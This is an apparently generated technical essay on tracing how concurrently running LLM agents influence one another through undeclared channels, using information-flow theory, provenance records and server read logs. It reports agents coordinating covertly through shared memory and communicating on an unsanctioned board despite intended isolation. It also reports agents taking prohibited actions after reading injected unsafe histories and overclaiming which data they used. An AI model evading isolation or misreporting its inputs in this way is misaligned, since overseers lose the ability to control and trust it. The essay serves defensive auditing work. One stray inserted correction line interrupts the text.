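# Tracking how concurrently running LLM agents affect one another: undeclared channels, provenance labels and the cost of isolation

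## What it means for one agent's run to change another's authorised effects

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model picks actions and ordinary software carries them out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, which starts when an event arrives, such as a customer's message. The runtime, meaning the software around the model, gathers session history, long-term memory and descriptions of the available tools into a prompt. The model replies with a tool call, and the runtime executes it and appends the result to a growing list of messages, any of which can change the next action. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a step limit.

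Many such agents now run at the same time. *CoAgent* (2026), a preprint on coordinating them, cites the parallel sub-agents of Claude Code, the background agents of OpenAI Codex and Cursor, and Kimi Agent Swarm, which runs up to a hundred agents on one job. Concurrent agents tend to share a database, a file store, a memory service, or the servers that run the model. One agent can therefore change what another does without sending it a message and without either agent exceeding its permissions. An engineer who has to explain a payment or a deletion needs to know which agents influenced it and through which channels.

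METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board in July 2026, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* repeats these figures.

### Runs, effects and channels

A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from first prompt to last action, and has its own identifier. When the same agent code serves two customers, there are two runs. An *effect* is a change outside the model, such as a payment, a database write or a sent message. An *authorised effect* is one that the run's permissions allow.

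That is a thin sense of "authorised". *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a preprint about agents competing over shared resources, uses the word only for actions within the work delegated to the agent. For example, a service account on a software build system may have permission to cancel any job in the project, while the agent's ticket covers a single pipeline. Cancelling somebody else's job is then permitted but unauthorised. The thin sense suits this problem better because it describes what the software checks, and the effects of interest here pass every such check.

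A *channel* is a path by which one run can influence another. It is a *declared channel* if the system's designers have stated that one run may influence the other that way. Otherwise it is an *undeclared channel*, whether it arose by accident or somebody built it on purpose.

Suppose an online shop has two agents. Run B handles complaints and may refund up to $200 per order. Run A edits notes about suppliers. The designers have declared one channel between them, a "recalled" flag in the orders table that A can set and B reads before deciding on a refund. A customer reports a broken lid on a $180 kettle. There is no recall, so the flag is off, and B would ordinarily refund $40 for the lid. But A has just written a note that this supplier's kettles tend to fail within weeks. A memory service condenses the shop's recent notes into a summary that every run loads at the start. B reads the summary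 and refunds the full $180.

Both sums are within B's limit, and $180 may be the better decision. But nobody decided that supplier notes should affect refunds, and now anyone who can get a sentence into those notes, such as a rival supplier writing to the address that A reads, can influence how much B refunds.

Models can use such paths to coordinate even when nobody mentions them. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran groups of four agents, each with a short arithmetic task and a key-value store. The prompt presented the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents. Two of the four held halves of one problem. In one group, the first agent had to find the digit sum of 861298, which is 34, and multiply it by the digit sum of 659838, which is 39 and which only the second agent could compute.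 Neither could reach the answer, 1326, alone. With a shared store, both agents in the pair submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 groups in one implementation and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had a private store with the same interface, no pair did so in either implementation.

A second researcher built the other implementation from a written protocol, without access to the original system. Most preprints in this area get less checking than that, though both researchers belong to the same group at Tampere University. The tasks are also artificial, because the pair could succeed only by using the store. A smaller result may be the most useful for anyone auditing a real system. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt, the number of groups in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry dropped from 50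 of 50 to 1 of 50, again in both implementations. The shared store was the same throughout, so whether one agent influenced another through it depended on an ordinary instruction to the reading agent.

### Why permission checks miss the refund

In the kettle case, an access-control system would allow every step. A may edit supplier notes, the memory service may read them and write a summary, B may read the summary, and B may refund $180. Each check covers one party and one object at one moment, so none of them covers the path that the four steps form together.

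Lampson described this gap in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He considered a customer who gives data to a service program written by someone else. Even if the system blocks every unauthorised access, the service can still pass the customer's data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing this the *confinement problem*. He listed obvious leaks, such as a permanent file or a message to another process, and less obvious ones, such as the amount on the bill, the locks that stop two programs from using a file at once, and the load that the service puts on the machine, which a concurrently running program can measure.

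He sorted these into storage, legitimate channels (the bill), and *covert channels*, which nobody intended for transferring information. An undeclared channel need not be covert in this sense. The shop's memory summary is meant to transfer information, but its designers never stated that it may carry A's opinions into B's refunds.

Lampson worried about secrets leaking out of a program, but the same paths can let in the influence that concerns the shop. His simplest remedy was total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, but he dismissed it as impractical. He also doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and agents have not made that easier.

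In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning criticised most access control mechanisms for governing immediate access to an object while ignoring the flow paths that a given set of access rights implies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, makes the same point. A sandbox controls whether an agent can access some data, but not where the data goes afterwards.

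### Labels and provenance

Denning attached a class to every piece of data and defined how classes combine. If a program computes a value from objects *a* and *b*, the result gets the *join* of their classes, the lowest class at or above both. Information may flow from *a* to *b* only if a relation between classes allows the class of *a* to flow into the class of *b*. Given a few mild assumptions, the classes form a *lattice*, a partial order in which every two classes have a join and a greatest lower bound.

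One of her examples carries over almost unchanged. In it, each class is a subset of a set of properties, such as medical, financial and criminal. A file that mixes medical and financial records has the class {medical, financial}, and its contents may flow only to places whose class includes both. If run identifiers replace the properties, the class becomes a *run label*, which names the runs that produced or influenced a piece of data. The join is then set union. If the summary draws on notes from run A and run C, its label is {A, C}, and anything that B computes from it has the label {A, B, C}.

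*Taint tracking* means passing such labels along as a system reads, transforms and writes data. If it works, the label on the $180 refund gives its *influence set*, meaning all the runs whose outputs reached it, directly or through intermediate steps. The label is available when the refund is paid, so a policy can act on it.

However, a label that only lists agents' names is not quite enough for the shop. A wrote both the recall flag and the note, and B reads the flag on every order, so the refund carries A's name even when the flag, a declared channel, was the only contact between them. To distinguish this from influence through the note, the system has to give the declared channel its own label or record the route each influence took.

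*Provenance* is a record of the routes by which events and data led to a given result, usually in the form of a graph. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, describes provenance for agents as a graph whose nodes are artifacts (documents, tool outputs, memory items) and steps (tool calls, memory reads), with typed edges for the relations between them. In the kettle example, the graph would show A's note, the summarising step, the summary, B's read and the refund. Provenance keeps this history, so it takes more storage and more computation to search than taint tracking, which compresses the history into a small tag that travels with the data.

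Wang and colleagues also separate what influenced an outcome from what supports it. A false memory item can cause an action without justifying it. Tracing effects across runs therefore requires all the influence edges, including those from items that don't justify the refund.

Labels can miss influence or record influence that didn't occur. One of the Tampere agents looked up a key it had written and got back 77, because a second agent had since stored its own result under the same name. The first agent judged the value incorrect and submitted its own answer, 52. Taint tracking would have put the second agent in that answer's influence set, even though the second agent didn't change the answer.

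The opposite error is harder to fix, and Denning described it with two short programs. The first sets *c* to false, then changes it to true only if *a* is false. The second sets *b* to false, then changes it to true only if *c* is still false. Run one after the other, they always leave *b* equal to *a*, but simple label-passing never puts *a*'s label on *b*. When *a* is true, the first program skips its second write, so *c* keeps a clean label. When *a* is false, *c* gets *a*'s label, but the second program skips its second write, so *b* keeps a clean label. Denning called this passing of information through a skipped write an *implicit flow*. Her remedy was to have a compiler find the skipped writes in advance and insert the missing label updates. Nobody can do that for a language model's decision not to write a note. If A writes warnings about bad suppliers and nothing about good ones,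 B also learns from the absence of a warning, but no label records that influence.

### The property to check

A precise definition of independence between runs has to refer to what would have happened otherwise. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined independence between users this way in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They modelled a system as a machine that takes a sequence of commands from various users and shows each user some output. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if deleting all of the first group's commands from any sequence leaves the second group's outputs unchanged.

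They also covered the case in which two groups may communicate only through a stated channel, defined as a set of commands. The test then deletes the first group's commands outside that set and keeps the rest. For the shop, this means keeping A's writes to the recall flag, deleting its edits to the supplier notes, and comparing B's refunds with and without those edits. B refunds $180 with the note and $40 without it, so the shop violates the policy.

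Their definition does not assume that permitted flows chain together. In Denning's, if information may flow from A to the summary and from the summary to B, it may also flow from A to B. The looser treatment seems right for agents, because a shop may want A to feed the summary and B to read it without wanting A to steer B.

*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "For agents the looser treatment is the better fit, since a shop may want A to feed the summary and B to read it, and still not want A to steer B."*

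Language models need one further change to the definition. Goguen and Meseguer assumed a deterministic machine, whereas a model that samples its words may refund $40 on one occasion and $180 on the next with nothing changed. The comparison therefore has to be between distributions. Write *E* for B's effects, *t* for B's task and starting state, *d* for the values that reach B on declared channels, *a* for everything else that A does, and ∅ for A's absence. The property is that, for every *t*, *d* and *a*,

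P(*E* | *t*, *d*, *a*) = P(*E* | *t*, *d*, ∅).

This means that if the values delivered on declared channels are held fixed, B's effects have the same distribution whether or not A is present and whatever A does.

"Held fixed" means that someone sets the values. If A is absent, a test harness has to write the recall flag instead. Selecting past orders where the flag happened to be off would give a weaker comparison, because a bad batch of kettles could cause both alarming notes from A and angrier complaints to B.

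Suppose B refunds the full price in 5 of 100 such cases without A and in 60 of 100 with A. The property fails, but no single refund proves it, so confirming a suspected path takes repeated runs with and without A. These tests can only sample A's possible behaviour, while the property covers all of it, including hostile behaviour. Exact equality is also very hard to achieve on shared hardware. Lampson allowed for a less demanding alternative, a limit on how much a covert channel can carry, and most operators will probably have to settle for something similar.

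### Three ways to change an effect

A can change what B *decides*. In the kettle refund, the note enters B's prompt and B chooses a different amount. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agent memory, warns that corrupt state can spread through shared memory faster than safety checks on each agent can contain it, because every agent trusts that memory.

A can also change whether policy *permits* the effect. Suppose the shop cuts the refund limit to $20 for any supplier under review, and one of A's edits puts the kettle supplier under review. B reads nothing new and still decides to refund $40, but the payment system now rejects the refund. Goguen and Meseguer's model includes this possibility. It keeps a table of permissions alongside the ordinary state and has commands that let one user grant or revoke another's abilities. A can also affect permission when the rules depend on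 influence. If the shop blocks every refund influenced by A's notes, A can stop a refund by writing a note that B happens to read.

Finally, A can change *when or whether* the effect happens without changing B's decision or permissions. A might keep the order's row locked until B runs out of steps, or cancel the job that would have issued the payment. An audit that records only amounts won't show that a refund arrived three weeks late, so *E* has to include times wherever they matter.

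*CoAgent* proposes *serializability*, the standard database defence against harmful interleaving, as the ideal for agents. Serializability guarantees that concurrent runs end up as if they had gone one after another in some order. This does not rule out the $180 refund, because the note is still in the summary even if A finishes before B starts.

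## Listing the shared resources and declaring the permitted channels

Tracing influence between two runs first requires a list of what they share. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) gives operating-system designers a procedure for making one. The designer makes a table with a row for each attribute of each shared resource and a column for each operation, then looks for attributes that one program can change and another can detect. With a few changes, the method also works for agents.

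### Building the matrix

The rows are attributes because two programs may have access to different attributes of the same resource, such as one that can check only whether a file is locked and another that can check only its size. For each operation, the analyst marks an attribute R if the operation references it and M if it modifies it. A row with both marks is a possible channel.

For the kettle refund, the matrix looks like this:

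| Attribute | Set flag (A) | Write note (A) | Summarise (memory service) | Load summary (B) | Refund (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall flag | M | | | | R |
| Supplier notes | | M | R | (R) | (R) |
| Summary | | | M | R | (R) |
| B's prompt | | | | M | R |

The marks in brackets come from a second step, which Kemmerer called *transitive closure*. The refund references B's prompt. Loading the summary modifies that prompt and references the summary, so the refund gets an R for the summary. Summarising modifies the summary and references the notes, so the refund also gets an R for the notes. The analyst repeats this until no new marks appear. The notes row then has an M from A and an R from the refund, which is the path that surprised the shop. The analyst would have missed this path without a column for the memory service, so background jobs need columns even though no agent calls them.

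Kemmerer set four minimum conditions for a channel that works by changing stored data. The sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and there must be some way to start both and keep their actions in the right order. He wrote that checking the last condition takes imagination, because he was looking for programs that collude. Accidental influence only requires one agent to write before another reads, so for agents it is safer to keep every pair that meets the first three conditions.

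Each remaining candidate then gets one of four verdicts: the parties already have a legal channel, the receiver learns nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same process, or there is a potential channel. Kemmerer's example was a toy file system with eight operations. Five attributes had both marks, and two of them were potential channels. One was the set of processes that have a file open. A process with read access can open the file or leave it alone, and a process with only write access can find out which by trying to lock it, without any of the file's contents passing between them.

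Kemmerer's "legal channel" verdict is too lenient for the shop. He could ignore a hidden route when a program was already allowed to send the secret openly, because the hidden route added little. By that rule, the supplier notes would be of no concern, because A and B already have a declared channel, the recall flag. But the flag holds one of only two values, while a note can contain any sentence. For agents, a candidate channel should be cleared only when a declared channel already carries the same information.

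His way of ranking channels also needs care, because a channel that carries very little information can still do harm. He estimated how many bits per second each channel could carry, then decided whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. That makes sense for stolen secrets, but in the shop a single bit that puts a supplier under review is enough to stop a refund.

### What the two runs share

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual design for an operating system that confines agents, lists the ways in which a confined agent could still pass information out. The agent could vary the time between calls, the size of its outputs, whether it makes a call, or which of several acceptable wordings it picks. Similar classes describe influence between runs. *Content* means the information in a value or text, *presence* means whether something exists or happened, *size* means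 how much of it there is, and *timing* means when it happens or how long it takes. The class matters for tracking because a label can stay attached to a sentence when it is copied, but there is nothing to label when a note is missing.

For a whole system, it is easier to give each run one column that combines the columns of all the operations it can call. The matrix below adds some common shared services to the shop. A vector store finds notes by similarity of meaning, and skills are saved instructions that agents load when they need them. A semantic cache returns an earlier answer to a similar question, and a prefix cache stores the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt. The marks cover only influence from A to B, so influence from B to A needs a separate pass.

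| Shared attribute | A | B | What carries the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders table: recall flag | M | R | Content (declared) |
| Orders table: row lock | M | R | Presence and timing: B's update fails or waits |
| Supplier table: review status | M | (R) | Content: the payment system applies a lower limit |
| Workspace: shared files | M | R | Content, or presence if B only checks that a file exists |
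| Container network: reachable services | M | R | Content of whatever A makes available |
| Tool-server session: filters left switched on | M | R | Content: B's search covers only the supplier A chose |
| Memory store: supplier notes | M | (R) | Content, and presence when a missing note looks like a clean record |
| Vector store: order of results | M | R | Presence: A's notes push others off the list |
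| Skills: refund instructions | M | R | Content |
| Quotas and budgets: calls left this hour | M | R | Size: a big job by A leaves B too few |
| Error messages: reason for a failure | M | R | Content and presence |
| Semantic cache: stored answers | M | R | Content: B gets an answer written for A |
| Prefix cache: stored prompt beginnings | M | R | Timing: B's reply starts sooner |
| Model server: requests batched together | M | R | Timing, and on some servers content |

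Most shops would not think of half of these rows as communication. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems, has a shorter list of seven channels. Five of them, including final answers and telemetry, cross the system's boundary, and the other two, messages between agents and agent memory, are internal. The frameworks its researchers examined had established, if imperfect, defences for the external channels and nothing comparable for the internal ones. The shop's refund went wrong through memory, so memory would be a sensible place to start.

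### Writing down what is permitted

Some of these paths are useful, and the designers should say which. A *channel manifest* is a list of the permitted ones. Each entry names the source run or role, the destination, the resource, the fields that may pass and the purpose. The shop's one declared channel, and another it might decide to add, would look like this:

| Source | Destination | Resource | Fields | Purpose |
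|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-notes role | Complaints role | Orders table | Recall flag, true or false | Decide whether a recalled product gets a full refund |
| Supplier-notes role | Complaints role | Memory summary | Product and number of reported faults | Tell customers about known faults |

The entries name roles because run identifiers do not exist until the runs start. The software can then match each new run to its role. It can also enforce the fields, for example by accepting a number but blocking a rival's persuasive sentence. Enforcing the purpose is harder, because once the fault count is in B's prompt, no field check can stop B from using it to set a refund. A tester can still use the stated purpose to identify which effects should stay the same when the fault count changes.

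Each manifest entry also has to cover the whole route from one agent to another. If the manifest listed A's write to the summary and B's read of it only as separate entries, a reviewer could not tell whether anyone had approved the two together.

Zhao and colleagues propose a manifest for each agent that lists its readable inputs, writable outputs, permitted tools, network limits and the points that require human approval. Each network permission names a domain, a path prefix, a method, a data type and a budget. The design also sets rules for which labelled inputs may reach which outputs, and an agent gets no interface for anything its manifest omits. This manifest covers one agent's dealings with the outside, while a channel manifest also identifies the run at the other end of the channel.

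Declaring a channel too broadly makes the manifest nearly useless. In Zarov, Course and colleagues' *Avalon-M1* (2026), a model plays a chief executive and up to eight specialists who share a message board, direct messages, a workspace and an archive. Every agent can also read the full trace of any teammate's work. This access may suit a team with one goal, but if the manifest declares it, a test that holds all declared values fixed would have little left to vary between teammates. Each post also returns a receipt showing how many teammates received it in full, in preview or muted, so readers' settings can influence the writer. A designer could miss this small channel by declaring only messages from writer to reader.

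### Checking real deployments

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) at Tencent's Zhuque Lab checked whether supposedly independent runs have no path between them. Across 15 public code repositories, they examined 14 deployments for evaluating coding, terminal, browser, desktop, mobile and business agents. They read the default settings and published launch instructions, then tested selected mechanisms with five local probes.

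Agents running in separate containers can still communicate. With one coding agent's default setup, information passed between two containers that shared no files. A similar transfer failed in another project, which gave each session its own network. Both used containers, so an auditor who recorded only that "runs are containerised" would not know whether the runs could communicate.

Other paths ran through shared accounts, applications and files rather than networks. Some browser tests ran separate sessions with the same accounts and application, so one session could leave data that another could find, even after the first had ended. In one scoring system, two attempts wrote results under different names but used the same workspace, where the second could overwrite the first's files. A retail benchmark separated its trials better by loading fresh data for each one.

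The browser path was identified by reading source code, and no transfer through it was demonstrated. Probes demonstrated the container transfer and the overwrite. The container probe used no language model, so it shows that the path was open but not that an agent would find it. Wu and colleagues tested separately whether agents act on what reaches them. Across four model setups and 20 scenarios, agents took a prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% after the researchers inserted another agent's half-finished, unsafe work into the history. They ran each scenario once per condition and used a modified model to write the unsafe histories, so real messages may influence agents less. Still, an open path deserves attention even if the agents at both ends usually behave well.

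### Channels that are clean alone and leak in pairs

A row called "memory store" can cover several channels. In *Entity-Collision*, Deng (2026) audited Engram, his own open-source memory system. In his tests, Alice may read only her own notes, and a filter removes Bob's from her search results. But the filter originally ran after the search had ranked everyone's notes together, so Bob's private notes could change the order of Alice's. If Bob had enough matching notes, they filled the candidate list and Alice's search returned nothing.

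A clean-up job caused a similar problem. It compared near-duplicate notes across owners and suppressed the less important one, so one agent could suppress another's note by writing something similar. Neither fault showed Alice any of Bob's text, but a third fault did expose content. A job that extracted facts from Alice's notes stored them with no owner, and Engram let everyone read such facts. Deng fixed all three faults, the first by dropping Bob's notes before the ranking.

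Deng also checked channels in pairs, because two components that are harmless separately can leak together. With seven channels, he classed 11 of the 21 pairs as independent, 8 as covered and 2 as gaps. With nine channels, he classed 17 of the 36 pairs as independent, 19 as covered and none as gaps.

Engram's keyword search shows how such a leak could arise. It computes relevance scores from statistics over everyone's notes, so Bob's notes affect the scores of Alice's. Deng regarded this as harmless because the next step uses only the rank of each note. He warned that this would need to be reassessed if a later feature used the raw scores. Someone who reviewed that feature and the search separately might not find a problem in either.

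His reasoning about ranks may be too optimistic. Keyword scoring gives less weight to common words, so if Alice searches for two words and Bob fills his notes with one of them, her notes containing the other word can rank higher. One person audited his own system, and "no gaps" depends on his judgement of each pair.

### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

Kemmerer said that his method increases assurance but doesn't guarantee finding every channel, partly because a matrix can only be as detailed as the description it is based on. When he moved from an English description of his file system to a formal specification, he found a new attribute, the result returned by a query. He also described a channel that exists only in the finished code. If the set of processes with a file open had a maximum size, one process could fill the set and cause an error for another.

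Timing channels are especially hard to list. Kemmerer included them, and showed how one program could signal to another by varying how long it held the processor. But the matrix only identified a shared attribute, and he had to invent the signalling scheme himself. The University of Texas lecture *Detecting Covert Channels* presents the method as one for storage channels, not timing channels.

Tom Van Vleck's account of work on the Multics operating system, published on the Multicians website, describes a demonstration in which text typed into one process came out of another a little later, with a few errors. The text was transmitted using page faults, the pauses while a computer fetches data into memory. A colleague pointed out that processor demand or disk caching would work as well. Van Vleck concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel", so a list of possible channels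 has to cover nearly every part of the machine.

Including combinations of channels makes the list longer. Nine channels form 36 pairs but 502 combinations of two or more, and Deng counts only the pairs. Running agents can also create new shared resources, such as a file with an agreed name, after the analyst has finished the matrix.

The tests that follow should not rely on the matrix alone. If the system labels what each run writes, an engineer can search for places where B read A's data without a matching manifest entry. Rerunning B with and without A and comparing B's effects can also detect influence through a resource that nobody listed. This comparison may miss an influence that appears only rarely, and a positive result does not identify the path. To find the path, the engineer can block the candidate rows of the matrix one at a time.

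## Labelling reads and writes in databases, files and services

The matrix shows how one run could influence another. To learn whether run A influenced a particular refund, the shop also needs a record of what each run wrote and read.

### The records to keep

For each write, the record should give the run, the step within the run, the object, its new version number and its *parent versions*, meaning the versions of any objects that went into it. A read needs only the run, the object and the version that the run saw. For the kettle refund, the main entries would be these:

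| Event | Run | Step | Object and version | Parent versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | A | 7 | Supplier note, version 3 | Supplier's email, version 1 |
| Read | M | | Supplier note, version 3 | |
| Write | M | 2 | Summary, version 12 | Supplier note, version 3 |
| Read | B | | Summary, version 12 | |
| Write | B | 5 | Refund, version 1 | Order, version 4; summary, version 12 |

The memory service's summarising job gets its own identifier, M. An engineer can start at the refund and follow the parents back through the summary and the note to run A.

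Version numbers keep unconnected runs out of the influence set. If B had loaded version 11 of the summary, which M wrote before A's note existed, the refund would not carry A's label. If all versions of the summary shared a single label, A would count as an influence on the refund whichever version B loaded.

Parent versions are harder to fill in because a model's output can depend on anything in its prompt, whereas a conventional program computes a value from known inputs. The cautious rule is to list every version the run has read so far, which will include some that made no difference to the output.

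The service that stores the data should record reads and writes, because an agent's transcript can show them in the wrong order. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, found this problem in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a model requests several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph's standard component runs them at the same time, and each takes effect when it finishes. The calls took effect out of order in 24 of 33 such turns, but the transcript listed the results in the requested order in all 33. Khan simulated the tools and their delays, so these counts don't predict how often this happens in real systems.

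### How the records connect two runs

Two runs that access the same object can depend on each other in three ways. The names below come from Adya's theory of database isolation, which describes how concurrent transactions can interfere.

| Dependency | Pattern | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Write-read | A writes a version and B reads it | B loads a summary containing A's note |
| Write-write | A writes a version and B writes the next one | B replaces A's note |
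| Read-write | B reads a version and A writes the next one | B refunds $180, then A corrects the note |

Write-read dependencies carry content from one run to another, so they account for most of the influence set. The engineer finds them by matching each read record to the write record with the same version.

A write-write dependency can show that one run erased another's work. Khan tested this on Letta, a server that gives agents persistent memory. Four agents shared one block of text, and each had to add its next step to a plan. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared because later writes replaced them. Anyone reading the plan afterward would see only the surviving steps, labelled with the runs that wrote them. Parent versions help reveal the loss, because if version 4 replaced version 3 without listing it as a parent, the writer of version 4 probably never saw version 3.

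In a read-write dependency, A's new version has not reached B, so it has not influenced B's refund. It does show that B's information was out of date if B had yet to act. Khan calls the harmful form *stale generation*. Suppose one agent reads an object at time *r*₁ and finishes its operation at time *w*₁, while a different agent writes the object at time *w*₂. Stale generation occurs when

*r*₁ < *w*₂ < *w*₁

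and the value that the first agent read differs from the one that the second agent wrote. In Khan's example, a flight agent reads a trip date of 14 June and starts drafting a booking. The user moves the trip to 21 June while the model is still generating, and the agent books the 14th. Databases have the same problem, but a model may take seconds or minutes between reading and acting, which leaves much more time for something to change.

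How often stale generation occurs depends heavily on how the agents share data. Khan ran a planner, an executor and a monitor that read and wrote a common workspace, and found it in 90 of 100 sessions. He found none in 500 sessions of five other designs, whose tools kept no shared state, and none in 600 public traces from six agent frameworks. His software could not parse the other 642 traces in that public collection.

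### Rebuilding reads from server traffic

Most agents do not report what they have read, but a server can log what it sends them. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that stores notes shared by several agents. Each note, called a shard, has a key, a version number and some text. When an agent fetches a shard, the server adds the key and version to that agent's log. Agents that use HTTP/1.1 need no code changes, but HTTP/2 can reorder requests, so agents that use it have to declare their reads.

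When an agent asks to save a shard, the server follows these steps:

1. It collects the versions in the agent's log, along with any reads that the agent has declared.
2. It locks the store and compares the logged version of every other shard with the current one. If any has changed, it rejects the save.
3. It checks that the shard being saved is still at the version the agent expected, and rejects the save if not.
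4. It saves the text, raises the version number by one and releases the lock.

Khan illustrates this with four agents fixing a bug in Django, a web framework. Two of them read version 3 of a database schema, which specifies PostgreSQL. Another agent then switches the schema to SQLite, creating version 4. When the agent writing the migration script tries to save it, the server finds version 3 in its log and rejects the save. The agent rereads the schema and rewrites the script for SQLite.

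Khan built the log to prevent conflicts, but it also contains the read records that the shop needs. The versions collected in step 1 can serve as the parents of whatever the agent saves. The server relies on agents to identify themselves honestly through an identifier in each request. Two runs that send the same identifier would share a log, so each run needs its own identifier for tracking.

Rejecting a save also creates new influence. Without the check, the migration agent would have finished its PostgreSQL script unaffected by the schema change. Because its save is rejected, it reads version 4 and writes a different script. That may well be the better outcome, but the agent that changed the schema now belongs in the script's influence set, so the server should record each rejection and the write that caused it.

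Such rejections can be very common. In one test, four agents running GPT-4o-mini designed a data pipeline, with each agent writing one component and reading all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves came from agents whose logs held an outdated version of another component. With it on, the count was 0 of 638, as expected, because the server uses the same comparison to count outdated saves and to reject them. The 590 is more informative, but it mostly reflects four agents writing at once. The share of outdated saves with the check off stayed between 90% and 94% across eight subject areas, from healthcare to gaming. With the check on, there were about 15 rejections per trial, nearly one for every successful save.

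Khan did not measure whether the 590 outdated saves produced worse designs. In a separate set of 600 trials, where each agent again had its own shard, a judge model rated every result coherent, with or without the check. The log is useful for tracking either way, because an engineer needs to know which version an agent received even when a newer one would have led to the same work.

### How much the server log misses

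An agent can fetch a shard at step 5 and use it again at step 12 from its conversation history, without sending the server another request. Khan calls such uses *hidden reads* and measured how common they were in 8,400 logged steps by groups of four GPT-4o-mini agents on coding tasks. The server received a fetch request in the same step for only 26.1% of the 128,622 references to shards. The share ranged from 16.4% to 48.9% across ten subject areas.

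He found the references by searching the agents' output for the exact names of shards. This search misses any use that doesn't name the shard, so the hidden share may be even larger. It also counts mentions that had no effect on the agents' work.

Most of the gap closes if the server keeps each log for the whole session, since the fetch at step 5 is then still on record at step 12. In a later test on the same kind of workload, Khan found that 99.8% of the shards that agents said they had used were in their logs. Fetches in the same step accounted for 44.3 percentage points and earlier fetches for 55.5. The total was nearly the same when he repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

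The 26.1% and the 99.8% therefore have different denominators, names found in the text for the first and the agents' own reports for the second. Khan's account of the 26.1% is also inconsistent, because he defines a hidden read in one place as one with no fetch in the same step and in another as one with no fetch earlier in the session. Only the same-step definition fits the large improvement from keeping the log.

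Khan puts true coverage below 70%, because agents claim to have used more than they did. He had a model and a human annotator check 400 pairs of a step and a shard. The model judged that 32% of the claimed uses were not genuine, and the human judged that 49% were not. Reducing 99.8% by 32% gives about 68%.

That reduction gives the share of claimed uses that were both logged and genuine, not the share of genuine reads that were logged. If agents make 1,000 claims, 680 of them genuine, and the log lacks 2 of the 1,000, it still covers at least 678 of the 680. But coverage of all genuine reads could be much lower than 99.8%, because agents may use shards that they don't report, and Khan has no count of those. The 400 pairs also came from a different workload. It is safest to assume that nobody yet knows what fraction of real influence such a log captures.

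If overclaiming makes between a third and a half of an agent's claims wrong, the shop also can't shorten the list of parent versions by asking the agent what it used.

The gap was much smaller in the workload that supplied the 400 pairs, where only 7.4% of reads were hidden. In that workload, a single agent worked on one target after another, and Khan's design made it fetch every shard at each step. The low figure is probably due more to that instruction than to the task. A simple remedy may therefore be to make agents fetch shared data again whenever they need it, although this lengthens their prompts.

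Khan also tried to recover reads from what the agent wrote. A keyword search found only 7.3% of the uses that the agent reported. Other models given the text found 59–77% of the reported uses, and 79–92% of the uses they named matched the agent's report. These scores measure agreement with self-reports that Khan found unreliable, so such a model may be useful for suggesting missing reads but not for ruling any out.

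Even a complete log records only what the server sent. In another experiment, Khan stopped some agents from fetching after step 5 and had them work from a copy of the text from step 0, but let them submit the current version number when they saved changes. The version checks passed because the outdated text was in the prompt and the server had no record of its use. To catch this, the software that builds the prompt must record which version of each object it inserts.

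Khan is the sole author of both preprints and ran the experiments himself, except for the outside annotation. The size of the gap in another system will depend on how its agents fetch and reuse data, so an operator should measure it there.

### Reads that lead to a decision but no write

Databases have their own protections against outdated reads, but these may not be enough for tracking. Under *snapshot isolation*, a transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began. When the transaction tries to commit, the database checks it for conflicts with other transactions. A transaction that has written nothing usually skips this check, because it has left nothing in the database that could be wrong.

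An agent can pass on a decision without writing anything. In Khan's study of concurrency anomalies, three gpt-4o agents handled support tickets. A reporter wrote the ticket, a triager read it and set a priority, and an engineer resolved the problem. Without protection, stale generation occurred in 33 of 100 sessions. Khan's form of snapshot isolation, which checked at commit whether anything the agent had read had changed, reduced this to 3 of 100.

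In the three remaining sessions, the reporter wrote the ticket twice. The triager read the first version and handed over to the engineer without writing anything to the store. Because there was no write to commit, the check never ran, and the engineer received outdated information. The sample is too small to say how common this is (95% confidence interval 0% to 6%), but the same problem would affect any tracking system that records reads only when a write follows.

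Stricter checking closes the gap by validating reads even when there is no write. A tracking system can do the equivalent by saving every read record immediately and treating a message to another agent as a write whose parents are the versions the sender has read. The triager's message would then point to version 1 of the ticket, and an engineer looking at the resolution later could see that version 2 already existed.

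Khan also tested whether outdated reads changed what agents did. He gave an agent the same context twice, changing only the shared value from the old version to the new one, and compared the decisions. In a controlled task where the agent chose one of three priorities, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded sessions, the effect depended on the agent's job. A reviewer agent that had looked at a document before anyone wrote it changed its verdict in all 43 cases. An engineer agent that could also read the ticket changed its resolution in 18 of 33 cases. An editor agent writing a definition from scratch changed its decision in none of 100 cases.

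Another model graded the free-text answers, and a person who checked 60 of the grades agreed with 59. The results support keeping complete read records and deciding separately which reads mattered. A rule that ignored all reads by "writers" would have been correct for this editor, but it could be badly wrong for an editor that revises existing text.

### Shared budgets and approvals

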